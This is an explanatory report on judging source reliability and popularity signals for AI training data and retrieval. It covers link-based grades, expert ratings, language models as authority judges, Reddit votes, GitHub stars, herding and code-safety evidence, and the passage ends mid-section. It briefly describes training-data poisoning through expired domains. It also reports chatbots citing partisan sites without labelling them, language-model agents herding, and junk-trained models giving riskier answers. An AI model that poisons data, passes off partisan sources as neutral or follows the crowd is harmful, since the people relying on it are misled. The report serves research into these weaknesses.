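The judge found that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm and declined to block the FTC's measures while the case continues. NewsGuard appealed, arguing in its brief that the investigation restricts its speech by imposing a financial burden, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* (Perlman, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 6 October 2026, the appeals judges questioned the company's lawyer about the kind of harm it had suffered, so the appeal was still undecided then.

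Media Matters, a liberal group that criticises conservative media, fared better. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025) reports that in August 2025 a judge blocked a similar demand to the group. Media Matters dropped its own case in May 2026 and announced that the FTC had agreed never to send it a substantially similar demand.

The advertising settlements don't stop AI developers from buying NewsGuard's ratings. But NewsGuard also sells to the advertising industry, and if it loses those customers, it may have less money to pay journalists to rate sites and update the ratings.

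### Grades computed from links

A program can grade sites by their links, so experts don't have to rate each one. PageRank, which Google's founders developed in the 1990s, counts a link as an endorsement and gives more weight to links from pages that score highly.

Imagine someone who surfs the web by clicking links at random and occasionally jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the share of time this surfer spends on it:

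PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

Here N is the number of pages on the web. The sum covers every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q, so a page divides its influence equally among the pages it links to. The damping factor d, usually 0.85, is the chance that the surfer clicks a link instead of jumping.

TrustRank, a variant designed to resist spam, changes only the destination of the jumps. The surfer always jumps to a page on a short list that people have checked:

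TR(p) = (1 − d) × v(p) + d × Σ TR(q)/L(q)

If page p is on the list, v(p) is 1 divided by the number of pages on the list. Otherwise, v(p) is 0, so p can gain trust only through a chain of links that starts at a checked page.

In a web of four pages, T and A link only to each other, as do two spam pages, S and H. PageRank doesn't distinguish the two pairs because it gives every page the same score x, where x = 0.15/4 + 0.85x, so x is 0.25.

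Now suppose someone has checked T and put it on the trusted list. The TrustRank equations for the honest pages are T = 0.15 + 0.85A and A = 0.85T. Substituting the second into the first gives T = 0.15/(1 − 0.85²), which is about 0.54, so A is about 0.46. For the spam pages, the equations are S = 0.85H and H = 0.85S, which both hold only if S and H are 0.

Small changes to the example show a weakness in each method. In the third column of the table below, the spammer has added a fifth page, K, that links to H. In the last column, there is no K, but A now links to S as well as T, perhaps because a spammer posted a link in A's comments.

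| Page | PageRank | TrustRank | PageRank with K added | TrustRank when A also links to S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (checked) | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| A | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| S (spam) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| H (spam) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| K (spam) | – | – | 0.03 | – |

PageRank gives every page a small score just for existing, so K has a score to pass on to H. With one extra page and no outside links, the spammer overtakes both honest pages. This trick doesn't work against TrustRank because no trust reaches K.

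TrustRank fails when a trusted page, or a page it links to, links to a bad page. In the example, A now links to S, so half of the trust A passes on goes to S. That trust then circulates between S and H, which link only to each other, and S ends up with more trust than T. The example exaggerates the danger because A has only two links. One bad link among hundreds would pass on far less trust.

Even without spam, links measure prominence more directly than accuracy. People link to a page because it is useful, famous or outrageous. PageRank also did poorly when Li and colleagues compared ways to filter training data for DCLM.

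### Predicting what an expert would say

A program can combine expert ratings with links to estimate ratings for sites that no expert has examined. It learns how links differ between sites that experts trust and sites they don't. Science Feedback, a non-profit that reviews scientific claims, built such a system and describes it in *SCENT*. Its developers observed that sites with low credibility tend to link to each other, as do sites with strict editorial standards.

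They began with 24,118 domains (sites identified by their web addresses) that experts had already rated for credibility, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. They then built a network with two kinds of connection. The first joined a domain to others that linked to it, using up to 1,000 linking pages per domain. They counted only linking pages that people had shared on social media, to leave out meaningless links such as those to advertising servers. The second joined domains that received links from many of the same places. The finished network also contained 716,857 unrated domains.

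The developers trained a model on 80% of the rated domains, used another 10% to choose between versions of it, and held out the last 10% for the final test. On the test domains, its predictions differed from the expert ratings by 0.11 on average.

This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how widely the ratings vary. If nearly all of them were between 0.6 and 0.8, a program that always guessed 0.7 would do just as well. The test also doesn't show how accurate the model is on the much larger group of unrated domains. Science Feedback chose rated domains partly because they tend to be influential and well connected, so an obscure site with few links is probably harder to grade. Since the model learns to reproduce the experts' ratings, it will also learn any bias in them.

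*A data-driven approach to supporting fact-checking and mitigating misinformation and disinformation* (*EPJ Data Science*, 2026) also predicts expert ratings from features of a domain. Features based on PageRank reduced prediction errors more than any others. This is consistent with the poor result for training data, because a well-linked site may have a good reputation while its pages do little to improve a model's test scores.

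The study reports that its model performed moderately on its own test data but well on independent datasets. This is unusual, since models generally do worse on data from elsewhere. The independent datasets may have contained more clear-cut cases.

### Scoring a site by its facts

Knowledge-Based Trust, a method from 2015, scores a site by the accuracy of its facts. A program extracts simple statements from the site's pages, such as where a person was born, and estimates how many are correct. An obscure site with accurate facts can outscore a famous site full of errors.

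The program also makes mistakes. If it misreads one statement in ten and every misreading produces a false statement, a site with no errors will appear 90% accurate. The method therefore has to estimate how often the program misreads a page as well as how often the page is wrong. It also needs correct answers to check statements against, and it may have to infer them from agreement between sites.

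This kind of score covers only what the program can check. A site could earn a high score with thousands of correct birthdays and then publish a false claim about a new medicine. Many of the claims people most want to verify are too recent or too complicated to appear in a table of simple facts.

### Language models as judges of authority

A language model's training data includes a great deal about well-known websites, so the model may be able to judge a source from its name alone. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested this with five models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. It compared the models' rankings of 10,000 web domains with the order given by their PageRank scores, from 0 to 9. The paper measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

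The largest model achieved the best result, 0.75, when it scored domains two at a time and the researchers averaged its scores. Scoring a whole list at once did almost as well, at 0.74, and needed far less computation. When one domain's PageRank was more than five points higher than the other's, the largest model picked the right one about 99% of the time.

Adding text from the sites often made the judgments worse. When the largest model scored whole lists, its correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.63, and the smallest Qwen model's fell from 0.67 to 0.29. Yao and colleagues suggest that long, varied passages drew the models' attention to the writing instead of the source. But text helped when two domains had nearly equal PageRank scores. The largest model chose correctly between such domains 37% of the time by name alone, which is worse than guessing, and 73% of the time with text.

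Yao and colleagues also asked the models to rank people, films and songs by authority, which they measured by the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on each. The highest correlations were about 0.9 for films and basketball players but only 0.53 for songs. This mainly tests whether a model knows what is famous, and fame doesn't make a basketball player an authority on diet, for example.

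A final experiment tested whether judging authority leads to better answers. Yao and colleagues wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, and collected ten web pages for each, deliberately mixing high and low PageRank. The model received either all ten pages or only the few it had ranked highest by one of three criteria. To judge authority, it was given only the pages' web addresses.

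| Model | All ten pages | Most relevant page | Most useful page | Most authoritative page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 48.3% | 51.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0% | 63.3% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.8% | 37.5% | 49.2% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 42.5% | 51.7% | 63.3% |

Choosing pages by authority gave the most correct answers with every model. Qwen3-14B answered 22 more of the 120 questions correctly than when it used all the pages, a gain too large to attribute to chance. Llama-3.1-8B gained only seven, though it reached 71.8% when it could use the three most authoritative pages. Choosing pages by relevance alone made four of the five models less accurate, presumably because a page that repeats a myth can still be on topic.

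The test conditions favoured the filter, however. Yao and colleagues chose subjects in which low-authority sites often give plausible but wrong answers, and gave every question a mix of high-authority and low-authority pages. In ordinary use, a system might retrieve mostly pages that are equally reputable, and the filter would then make less difference.

They also acknowledge that PageRank is an imperfect standard. It is slow to recognise new sources, and some official websites score low because few sites link to them. A model that rates such a site higher than PageRank does may be right.

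### Where a grade for the whole site fails

A site's grade is an average, and on many sites accuracy varies from article to article. Suppose 98% of one outlet's articles are accurate and 70% of another's are. Excluding the second outlet removes 30 false articles in every hundred but also 70 accurate ones, and 2% of the first outlet's articles will still be false. That may be a good tradeoff when several reliable outlets cover the same story, but a bad one when the excluded outlet is the only one that sent a reporter.

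Authority also varies by subject. Yao and colleagues give the example of a respected academic blog that has a lower PageRank than a mainstream news aggregator but is more authoritative on its own topic. When a platform hosts thousands of independent writers at one web address, they may all get the same grade.

Most sites have no expert rating. Microsoft, which shows NewsGuard's ratings to students in its Search Coach tool, says they cover more than 7,500 sites. These account for about 95% of the news and information people share online in the US, the UK, Germany, France and Italy. Microsoft warns that an unrated site isn't necessarily bad, since it may just have a small audience. A system that excludes every unrated site will lose local papers and specialist publications. If it treats unrated sites as average instead, the owner of a badly rated site can escape the rating by registering a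 new address. Predicted scores such as SCENT's fill the gap but are probably least dependable for small and new sites.

A domain can also keep its grade after the publisher that earned it has gone. When an owner lets a domain registration lapse, someone else can buy the domain. Old links still point there, so the new owner inherits its PageRank, and anyone using an old list of trusted domains will still trust it. Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that this is a practical way to poison training data. Some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents later. An attacker who buys expired domains on the list controls what those addresses deliver.

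Expert raters can respond to a site's sale if they notice it. News Literacy Matters' *What is NewsGuard and how does it work* (2019) says that NewsGuard updated its ratings every three months, or sooner after events such as a change of ownership. A developer who uses a saved copy of the ratings won't get these updates until the next download. Comparing each page's hash with that of an earlier version, as the W3C group suggested, would reveal changes, but would also flag every legitimate edit.

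Some political groups run websites that look like local newspapers and have similar names. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes two in Alaska, which had a closely fought Senate race. The Alaska Independent belonged to a group called American Independent Media, and The Alaska Navigator belonged to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group. The Juneau Independent, a real local publication, had to explain that it had no connection with the similarly named site. A model that rates authority by web address could easily classify either political site as an ordinary newspaper.

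NewsGuard tested how often chatbots cite such sites and published the results in *Politico* on 25 September 2026. Its analysts put election questions to seven chatbots, using prompts that involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site of this kind, and only one answer labelled a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

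ChatGPT cited such sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. If each chatbot gave 24 answers, as the total implies, those shares are 17 answers and seven, which are too few to rank the chatbots in between reliably. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period, so the gap doesn't necessarily reflect political bias in the chatbots.

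The 48.2% is probably higher than the rate for election questions in general, because the prompts involved sites that NewsGuard had already picked out. The audit counted citations, not false statements, and a partisan site can report a candidate's voting record correctly. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Nobody outside the company has repeated the audit.

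## Votes and engagement as a filter for training data

Expert ratings and links mostly grade whole sites, but readers also judge individual items when they vote for a post, star a software project or share a message. The platform's count of such attention or use is called a popularity signal. It costs a developer almost nothing to collect, and it can identify a good page on an obscure site that no expert has rated.

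### Reddit votes and WebText

Reddit users post links and vote them up or down, and a post's karma is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. OpenAI used karma to build WebText, the training set for its 2019 model GPT-2. Radford, Wu and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) that Common Crawl contained too much unintelligible text and that filtering a whole crawl by hand would have been far too expensive. Instead, they collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma. They treated karma as a rough sign that other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny".

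This rule yielded 45 million links. For GPT-2, the team left out Wikipedia and any links created after December 2017. After removing duplicates and cleaning the text, they had just over 8 million documents, totaling 40 gigabytes. The largest version of GPT-2 beat the best earlier results on seven of eight standard tests of predicting text, without training on any of the eight.

So pages chosen by votes can train a good model. But it's unclear how much the votes contributed, because GPT-2 also had more than ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's previous model. A direct test would compare two otherwise identical models, one trained on WebText and the other on an equal amount of text from Reddit links regardless of karma.

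Other developers copied the idea anyway. OpenWebText, a dataset described in *Zero-shot Text Classification With Generative Language Models* (2019), consists of pages linked from Reddit posts with more than 3 karma. WebText was also part of the reference set for GPT-3's filter, so Reddit votes influenced the grades of pages that nobody had posted on Reddit. DCLM's classifier was also trained partly on well-rated Reddit posts.

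In the Stanford lecture *Data, Data, and Data*, Held points out that this kind of selection gives extra weight to genres that are popular on Reddit, such as news. A good page on a subject that few Reddit users care about may never get three votes.

WebText's threshold was very low, however. It removed links that almost nobody had liked and treated the rest the same, whether they had 3 karma or 30,000.

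### GitHub stars

GitHub is a website where programmers publish code in projects called repositories. Users can give a repository a star, much as they might like or bookmark a post. Some earlier datasets, including The Pile, used stars as a proxy for good code.

In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested repository stars as a proxy for code quality for BigCode, an open research collaboration. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on Python, Java and JavaScript files, then had the models write small programs from written descriptions and ran tests on the code. A model trained only on repositories with at least five stars did significantly worse than one trained without the filter. Three other filters had modest effects, and one of them, a stricter removal of near-duplicates, could improve the results.

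The star filter also removed far more data than the others. It cut the training set by 69%, from 268 gigabytes to 83, while each of the others removed between 5% and 20%. If all the models trained for equally long, the one trained on starred code processed each file about three times as often. Some of the damage may therefore come from less varied data rather than from a problem with starred code itself. Training another model on a random 31% of the files would separate the two explanations.

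Stars may also be a poor guide to individual files. A star applies to a whole repository, which may contain both careless and excellent code. A clear, useful script by an unknown programmer may have no stars.

Developers also use stars to decide which projects to try. In a survey reported in *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018), 73% of participants said they considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. Of these, 29.3% said stars were only one of several factors, along with code quality and how recently anyone had worked on the project. One participant ignored exact numbers but noticed whether a project had hundreds, thousands or tens of thousands of stars.

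A project with many stars will therefore attract more users, and some of them will star it too. The count can grow this way even if nobody buys stars, and two equally good projects can end up with very different totals.

### How a crowd can settle on the wrong option

In 1992, Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published economic models of this kind of herding. They described information cascades, in which people follow earlier choices instead of their own judgement.

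Suppose people choose one after another between two software libraries, A and B, and A is better. Each person has tried both briefly and formed a private impression of which is better, and this impression is right with probability 2/3. Each person sees all the earlier choices but not the impressions behind them. Everyone reasons correctly and tosses a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced.

The first person has only a private impression to go on, so the choice is A with probability 2/3. The second person can work out the first person's impression from that choice. If the second person's impression agrees with it, the two make the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and the second person tosses a coin. This gives three possible results for the first two people:

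- Both choose A, with probability 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9.
- Both choose B, with probability 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9.
- They choose differently, with probability 2/9.

If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. If both choose B, the third person should choose B even with a private impression in favour of A. The first person's choice cancels that impression. The second person's choice is weaker evidence, since it may have come from a coin toss, but it still favours B.

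The third person would now choose B whatever their own impression was, so their choice tells the fourth person nothing new. The fourth person faces the same decision and also chooses B, as does everyone afterwards. By the same reasoning, two matching choices of A lead everyone to choose A. The result depends only on which matching pair comes first:

P(wrong) = (2/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7

That is about 29%, barely better than the 33% error rate of one person. Adding a million people doesn't help. By contrast, three people who judged independently and took a majority vote would be wrong 7 times in 27, or about 26% of the time. With 101 independent judges, the majority would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

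In this model, B can have a thousand users even though only the first two choices carried any information and nobody cheated or reasoned badly. Real crowds are less extreme because some people ignore the count and others know the product well, and both can add new information.

A platform could reduce the problem by hiding its counts at first. If 11 people chose before seeing any count and everyone else followed their majority, the crowd would be wrong about 12% of the time.

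### Herding among people

Music Lab, an experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006, is a classic test of herding. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and reanalyses its data. Participants visited an online music market where they could listen to and download 48 unfamiliar songs. In one copy of the market, or "world", they saw no download counts. In eight other worlds, they saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

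The researchers did this twice, first with the songs in a random grid and then with the songs listed in order of downloads. Both times, visible counts made success more unequal and less predictable, and the effect was stronger when the counts also set the order. Songs that gained an early lead by chance could become hits even if they were not especially popular in the world without counts.

The counts still contained useful information. Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share of downloads with its share in the world without counts. The correlation was 0.74 when people only saw the counts and 0.56 when the counts also set the order.

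In a 2013 randomised experiment, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor showed that a single arbitrary positive rating could start herding. Under a rule like WebText's, one early upvote that attracts another could be enough to bring a link up to the required 3 karma.

However, human cascades often correct themselves. In a later study, Salganik and Watts found that songs with strong appeal eventually recovered from a bad start. Van de Rijt's 2022 reanalysis of Music Lab found that popularity came closer to the songs' underlying appeal as more people made choices.

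Hashemi and colleagues repeated this analysis by splitting the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half. In 15 of the 16 worlds with visible counts, the later downloads were closer than the earlier ones to the ranking from the world without counts. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 when the counts were only displayed, and from 0.58 to 0.66 when they also set the order. An older count may therefore be a better guide than a new one, at least when people make the choices.

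### Herding among language models

Hashemi and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs, so that the models' training data could not include anything about the songs' popularity, and gave the models only the titles and lyrics. Each agent was a copy of a model with an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music. It chose four songs by title, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one.

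Every model had 17 worlds. One contained 1,440 agents who saw no counts. Eight worlds of 720 agents each showed how many recommendations each song had received, with the titles in random order. Another eight showed the counts and put the most recommended songs first. The whole experiment used 168,480 agents.

The main measure was Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the songs' shares of recommendations in a world with visible counts to their shares in the independent world:

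D = Σ p(i) × log[p(i)/q(i)]

Here p(i) is song i's share when agents see counts, and q(i) is its share when they don't. D is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical.

The models' average divergence was about nine times the human level when agents saw the counts, and about four times when the counts also set the order. Divergence grows faster than the shift in songs' shares, so these multiples don't measure how much further the shares moved. If two songs would get 50% each without influence, a change from a 60–40 split to a 79–21 split multiplies the divergence by about nine.

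Models that reason before they answer diverged less. The other models diverged 2.4 times as far when agents saw the counts and 3.2 times as far when the songs were ordered by count. With ordered songs, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

Hashemi and colleagues also tested whether a song's popularity depended more on its underlying appeal or on the first few choices. The table below gives two correlations for each group. "Appeal" compares a song's popularity with its popularity in the independent world. "First 30" compares its popularity among the first 30 participants or agents with its popularity among everyone after them.

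| Group | Appeal, counts shown | First 30, counts shown | Appeal, counts set order | First 30, counts set order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

When people saw only the counts, appeal predicted later success much better than the first 30 choices did, but for both groups of models the first choices were the better predictor. Gemma 3 4B was again the extreme case. When counts set the order, the choices of its first 30 agents predicted the later results almost perfectly (0.998), while appeal barely predicted them (0.118).

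Some of the high correlations may reflect similar tastes. All the agents in a world were copies of one model, and even without counts, their recommendations were more concentrated on a few songs than people's downloads were. Early and later agents might therefore agree without influencing each other. But shared taste can't explain why the same songs did so differently in parallel worlds. In the non-reasoning models, the difference between worlds was more than twice as large as among people.

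The models' cascades also didn't reliably correct themselves. When the counts set the order, the average change between the first and second halves was close to zero. Longer runs might have produced a correction.

The comparison with people has some weaknesses. People listened to real songs and chose how many to try, while the agents read lyrics and always assessed four. Letting agents assess 12 songs reduced the average divergence from 1.19 to 0.75 when songs were ordered by count. On the other hand, people were more likely than most models to choose songs near the top of a list, regardless of which songs were there. This may have made people seem to care more about popularity in the ordered list than they did, so the true gap there could be larger.

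Models that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to herd less, and Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to be less susceptible in simple tasks like this one. But if agents like the weaker models in this experiment started giving stars or votes on a public site, a large count might reflect little more than the preferences of the first few voters.

### The "Brain Rot" experiment

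Cascades can make a count a poor guide to quality. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, investigated whether popular text can harm a model. They used about a million public posts from Twitter, now X, from 2021 to 2023. They measured a post's popularity by its total likes, retweets, replies and quotes.

The researchers called a post junk if it had fewer than 30 tokens and a popularity above 500, which put it in roughly the top 3%. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and a popularity of 0. The control text came to only 1.22 million tokens, so they used the same amount of junk.

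They started with four finished models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B. The number before each B is the model's size in billions of parameters. They continued each model's pre-training on the posts, then trained it on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers to restore its ability to follow instructions.

To test for a dose response, they also mixed junk and control posts in different proportions. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on three tests. ARC-Challenge is the harder part of the ARC science questions, which the model had to answer by reasoning step by step. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text. AdvBench consists of harmful requests. GPT-4o rated how risky the responses were, so a higher score is worse.

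| Share of junk | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Reasoning got worse with every increase in junk. The AdvBench risk hardly changed at 20% junk, jumped at 50% and then stayed roughly level. Even training on the control posts made the model somewhat worse than the original on all three tests.

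The other models also did worse after training on junk than after training on control posts, but Llama 3 8B had the largest loss on reasoning:

| Model | ARC-Challenge, control | ARC-Challenge, junk | AdvBench risk, control | AdvBench risk, junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 | 57.2 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 | 83.5 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 | 31.4 | 71.2 | 88.0 |
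| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 86.4 | 39.0 | 46.4 |

Xing and colleagues also gave the models a personality test and reported increases in "dark traits". The size of the increase varied a lot between models. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 39.7 with control posts to 75.7 with junk, but Qwen2.5 7B's rose only from 0.3 to 1.1.

Further training repaired only part of the damage. The researchers gave the junk-trained Llama ten times as many instruction examples, totaling 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, but its ARC-Challenge score remained 17.3 points below the original model's.

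In a separate experiment, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by their content, marking them as junk if they were, for example, sensational, misleading or superficial. Its labels matched human graders' 76% of the time. Training on this kind of junk did less damage. Llama's ARC-Challenge score fell from 76.6 to 67.7, and using a mix with 20% better posts restored it completely. Popularity was only weakly related to these quality labels, so it evidently captures something that grading the text can miss.

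### Popularity or length?

The main experiment compared short, popular posts with long, unpopular ones, so it couldn't show which difference mattered. Xing and colleagues therefore repeated it with Llama 3 8B, selecting posts by length alone and by popularity alone. The table gives the difference between the junk and control results:

| Basis for selecting posts | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk |
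|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Popularity only | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Both | −14.9 | −18.7 | +20.8 |

Popularity had the larger effect on reasoning, while length had the larger effect on long texts and especially on risk. The rise in AdvBench risk from 68.0 to 88.8 seems to come mainly from training on short posts, so it is not good evidence that popular text makes models unsafe.

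The reasoning failures also differed. The model gave no reasoning in 29.8% of its wrong answers to ARC-Challenge after training on posts that were merely short, and in 74.8% after training on posts that were both short and popular.

It's not clear what makes popular posts harmful. Repetition is an unlikely explanation, since exact duplicates were less common in the junk posts (5.1%) than in the control posts (14.1%). The junk posts were angrier and more negative, but Xing and colleagues don't claim to have shown that this caused the damage. Popular posts may also cover different topics from the control posts.

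In a further test, Llama trained on randomly chosen posts scored 66.8 on ARC-Challenge, roughly midway between its scores with junk and control posts. Its AdvBench risk was 83.1, much closer to the 88.8 with junk posts than to the 68.0 with control posts. Much of the difference between the junk and control results therefore comes from the control posts, which were unusually long for Twitter. About half of all posts in the collection had 30 tokens or fewer, so a random sample is also mostly short text.

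The original model scored 77.2 on ARC-Challenge. After further training on C4, which is ordinary web text, it scored 66.6, about the same as after training on random posts, so some of the loss must come from the extra training itself. C4 did much less damage than junk on RULER, where the model scored 90.3 after C4 and 71.0 after junk.

The experiment was also very small. FineWeb contains more than ten million times as many tokens as the junk set. The four main models had at most 8 billion parameters, though in a check with a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the ARC-Challenge score fell about five points from the original model's. All the posts came from one platform, and the models had already finished their main training. A developer who mixes a few popular posts into a huge and varied collection from the start might see no effect.

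OpenAI used Reddit votes to find web pages for WebText, while Xing and colleagues suggest screening out posts with high engagement. These approaches are compatible because they apply votes to different things. OpenAI used votes on links to pages outside Reddit, and a link needed only 3 karma. Xing and colleagues counted reactions to the posts themselves and chose the most popular 3%, then kept only the short ones. A low threshold can remove links that nobody wanted without favouring whatever spreads fastest. Before setting a higher threshold, a developer could train one model on items above it and another on items below it, with the same amount of text and typical length in both sets.

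## Stars and downloads as evidence that something is safe

People who choose software tend to treat a high number of stars or downloads as a sign of safety as well as quality. A reasonable argument for this is that if thousands of people had installed a harmful program, some would probably have noticed and complained.

### When use is good evidence

The argument depends on four conditions:

- Users can see the harm.
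- Those who see it report it where others will find the report.
- The count reflects real people who used the item.
- The item has not changed since they used it.

A simple model shows how much each condition matters. Let v be the chance that a user of a harmful item notices the harm, r the chance that someone who notices it reports it, and n the number of real people who have used the current version. If users act independently, the chance that a harmful item has no reports is

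P(no report) = (1 − v × r)ⁿ

Suppose 12% of the skills on a hub are malicious, as in the first ClawHub audit, and nobody reports a harmless one. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a skill with no reports is malicious. The values of v and r in the table are invented, and every skill except the first shows 4,000 downloads.

| Skill | v | r | n | Chance that it is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
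| No users yet | – | – | 0 | 12% |
| All conditions met | 1% | 10% | 4,000 | 0.25% |
| Harm is better hidden | 0.01% | 10% | 4,000 | 11.6% |
| Users seldom report harm | 1% | 1% | 4,000 | 8.4% |
| 99% of downloads are fake | 1% | 10% | 40 | 11.6% |
| New version with 100 users | 1% | 10% | 100 | 11.0% |

So use can be strong evidence of safety, even when only one user in a thousand would notice harm and report it. But if any one of the conditions fails badly, the same 4,000 downloads are much weaker evidence. Real users aren't fully independent either. In an information cascade, they may check an item less carefully because many others have installed it.

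### Popular code with hidden flaws

Harm can go unnoticed even when nobody is hiding it. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, readers vote answers up or down and the asker can mark one as accepted. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Fischer, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether these signals help readers find secure code.

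They collected 25,855 code snippets that seemed to use Java security functions, searched for near-copies among them and read the 8,690 that had at least one. They called an answer insecure if any of its snippets broke a list of rules, for example by using an outdated cipher. By this standard, 785 answers were secure and 644, or 45%, were insecure.

Votes didn't help anyone avoid insecure code, though voters did not generally prefer it. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones, but when Fischer and colleagues compared the answers by rank, the difference was not significant (p = 0.97). A few very popular insecure answers probably account for the gap. Threads with insecure answers also averaged almost twice as many views, but in the rank comparison that difference was negligible in size, although statistically significant.

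Acceptance was no better as a guide. Of the 536 accepted answers, 239 were insecure, which is again 45%.

The worst results were for encrypted connections, where 355 of 505 answers were insecure. A program that opens such a connection should check the server's certificate, which proves the server's identity, and report an error if the check fails. Many answers remove the error by making the program accept any certificate. The connection then works, so a programmer who copies the code has good reason to vote for it. But an attacker who intercepts the connection can now pose as the server without the programmer or the program's users seeing anything unusual.

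Few people reported the problem. In the largest group of insecure near-copies, which contained 32 answers, one answer warned readers not to use the code in a finished product, six had comments about the flaw, and 25 had no warning. Even so, the people who asked the questions accepted 13 of the 32.

An answer can also become unsafe after it is posted, even if nobody edits it. Programmers once relied on MD5, a method for computing hashes, but attackers exploited its weaknesses in the Flame malware of 2012. The number of Stack Overflow answers recommending MD5 did not peak until 2014. Votes cast before a flaw was known still count afterwards, so an old answer can keep a score that it would not get today.

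Bad answers also spread beyond the site. Fischer and colleagues cite earlier research that found insecure Stack Overflow snippets in 196,403 Android apps.

### How much information votes carry

*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) concluded that Stack Overflow's feedback was not reliable enough to judge security. It examined insecure snippets that had ended up in Android apps. The answers containing them had low scores, so votes can be of some use. However, insecure answers with a security warning scored significantly higher than those without one. Voters may have been rewarding the warning, but someone who saw only the score could mistake it for approval of the code.

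An author's reputation, which grows with votes on earlier posts, also gives a little evidence that an answer's code is secure. Among the answers that Fischer and colleagues examined, 34% of the 208 written by users with at least 20,000 reputation points were insecure, compared with 47% of those written by everyone else. Many of the high-reputation users probably earned their points in areas other than security.

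A much larger study found almost no relationship between votes and quality. In *On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance*, Mignard, Costiou and Etien (2026) analysed 265,363 notebooks (documents that combine code with its output) from Kaggle, a machine learning competition site where users can upvote notebooks they like. They checked the code with two programs, one for general Python practice and one for mistakes specific to machine learning.

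Upvotes had a negligible rank correlation with quality, at 0.015 for general Python practice and −0.079 for machine learning practice. Their correlation with competition results was 0.0007, which is more surprising because code that performs well should be useful to anyone who copies it.

The analysis treated every version of a notebook as a separate item. Drafts probably get few votes whatever their quality, so including them may have hidden a relationship between votes and quality among the notebooks people read. Mignard and colleagues cite a study by Quaranta and colleagues in which the most upvoted notebooks followed good practice slightly more often, although the sample was small and its notebooks had already been selected for quality. They also cite Bafatakis and colleagues, who found that Python snippets on Stack Overflow with fewer violations of coding rules tended to get more votes.

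Kaggle also ranks its users, and ranks based on measured competition results were more informative than ranks based on upvotes. Users ranked highly for competition results made fewer machine learning mistakes than other users, though slightly more general Python errors. A high rank for published code, which depends on upvotes, did not predict quality.

None of this measures safety directly. But if voters don't reliably recognize good practice, which readers can look for in the code, there is little reason to expect them to detect deliberately hidden harm.

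### Counts that don't measure use

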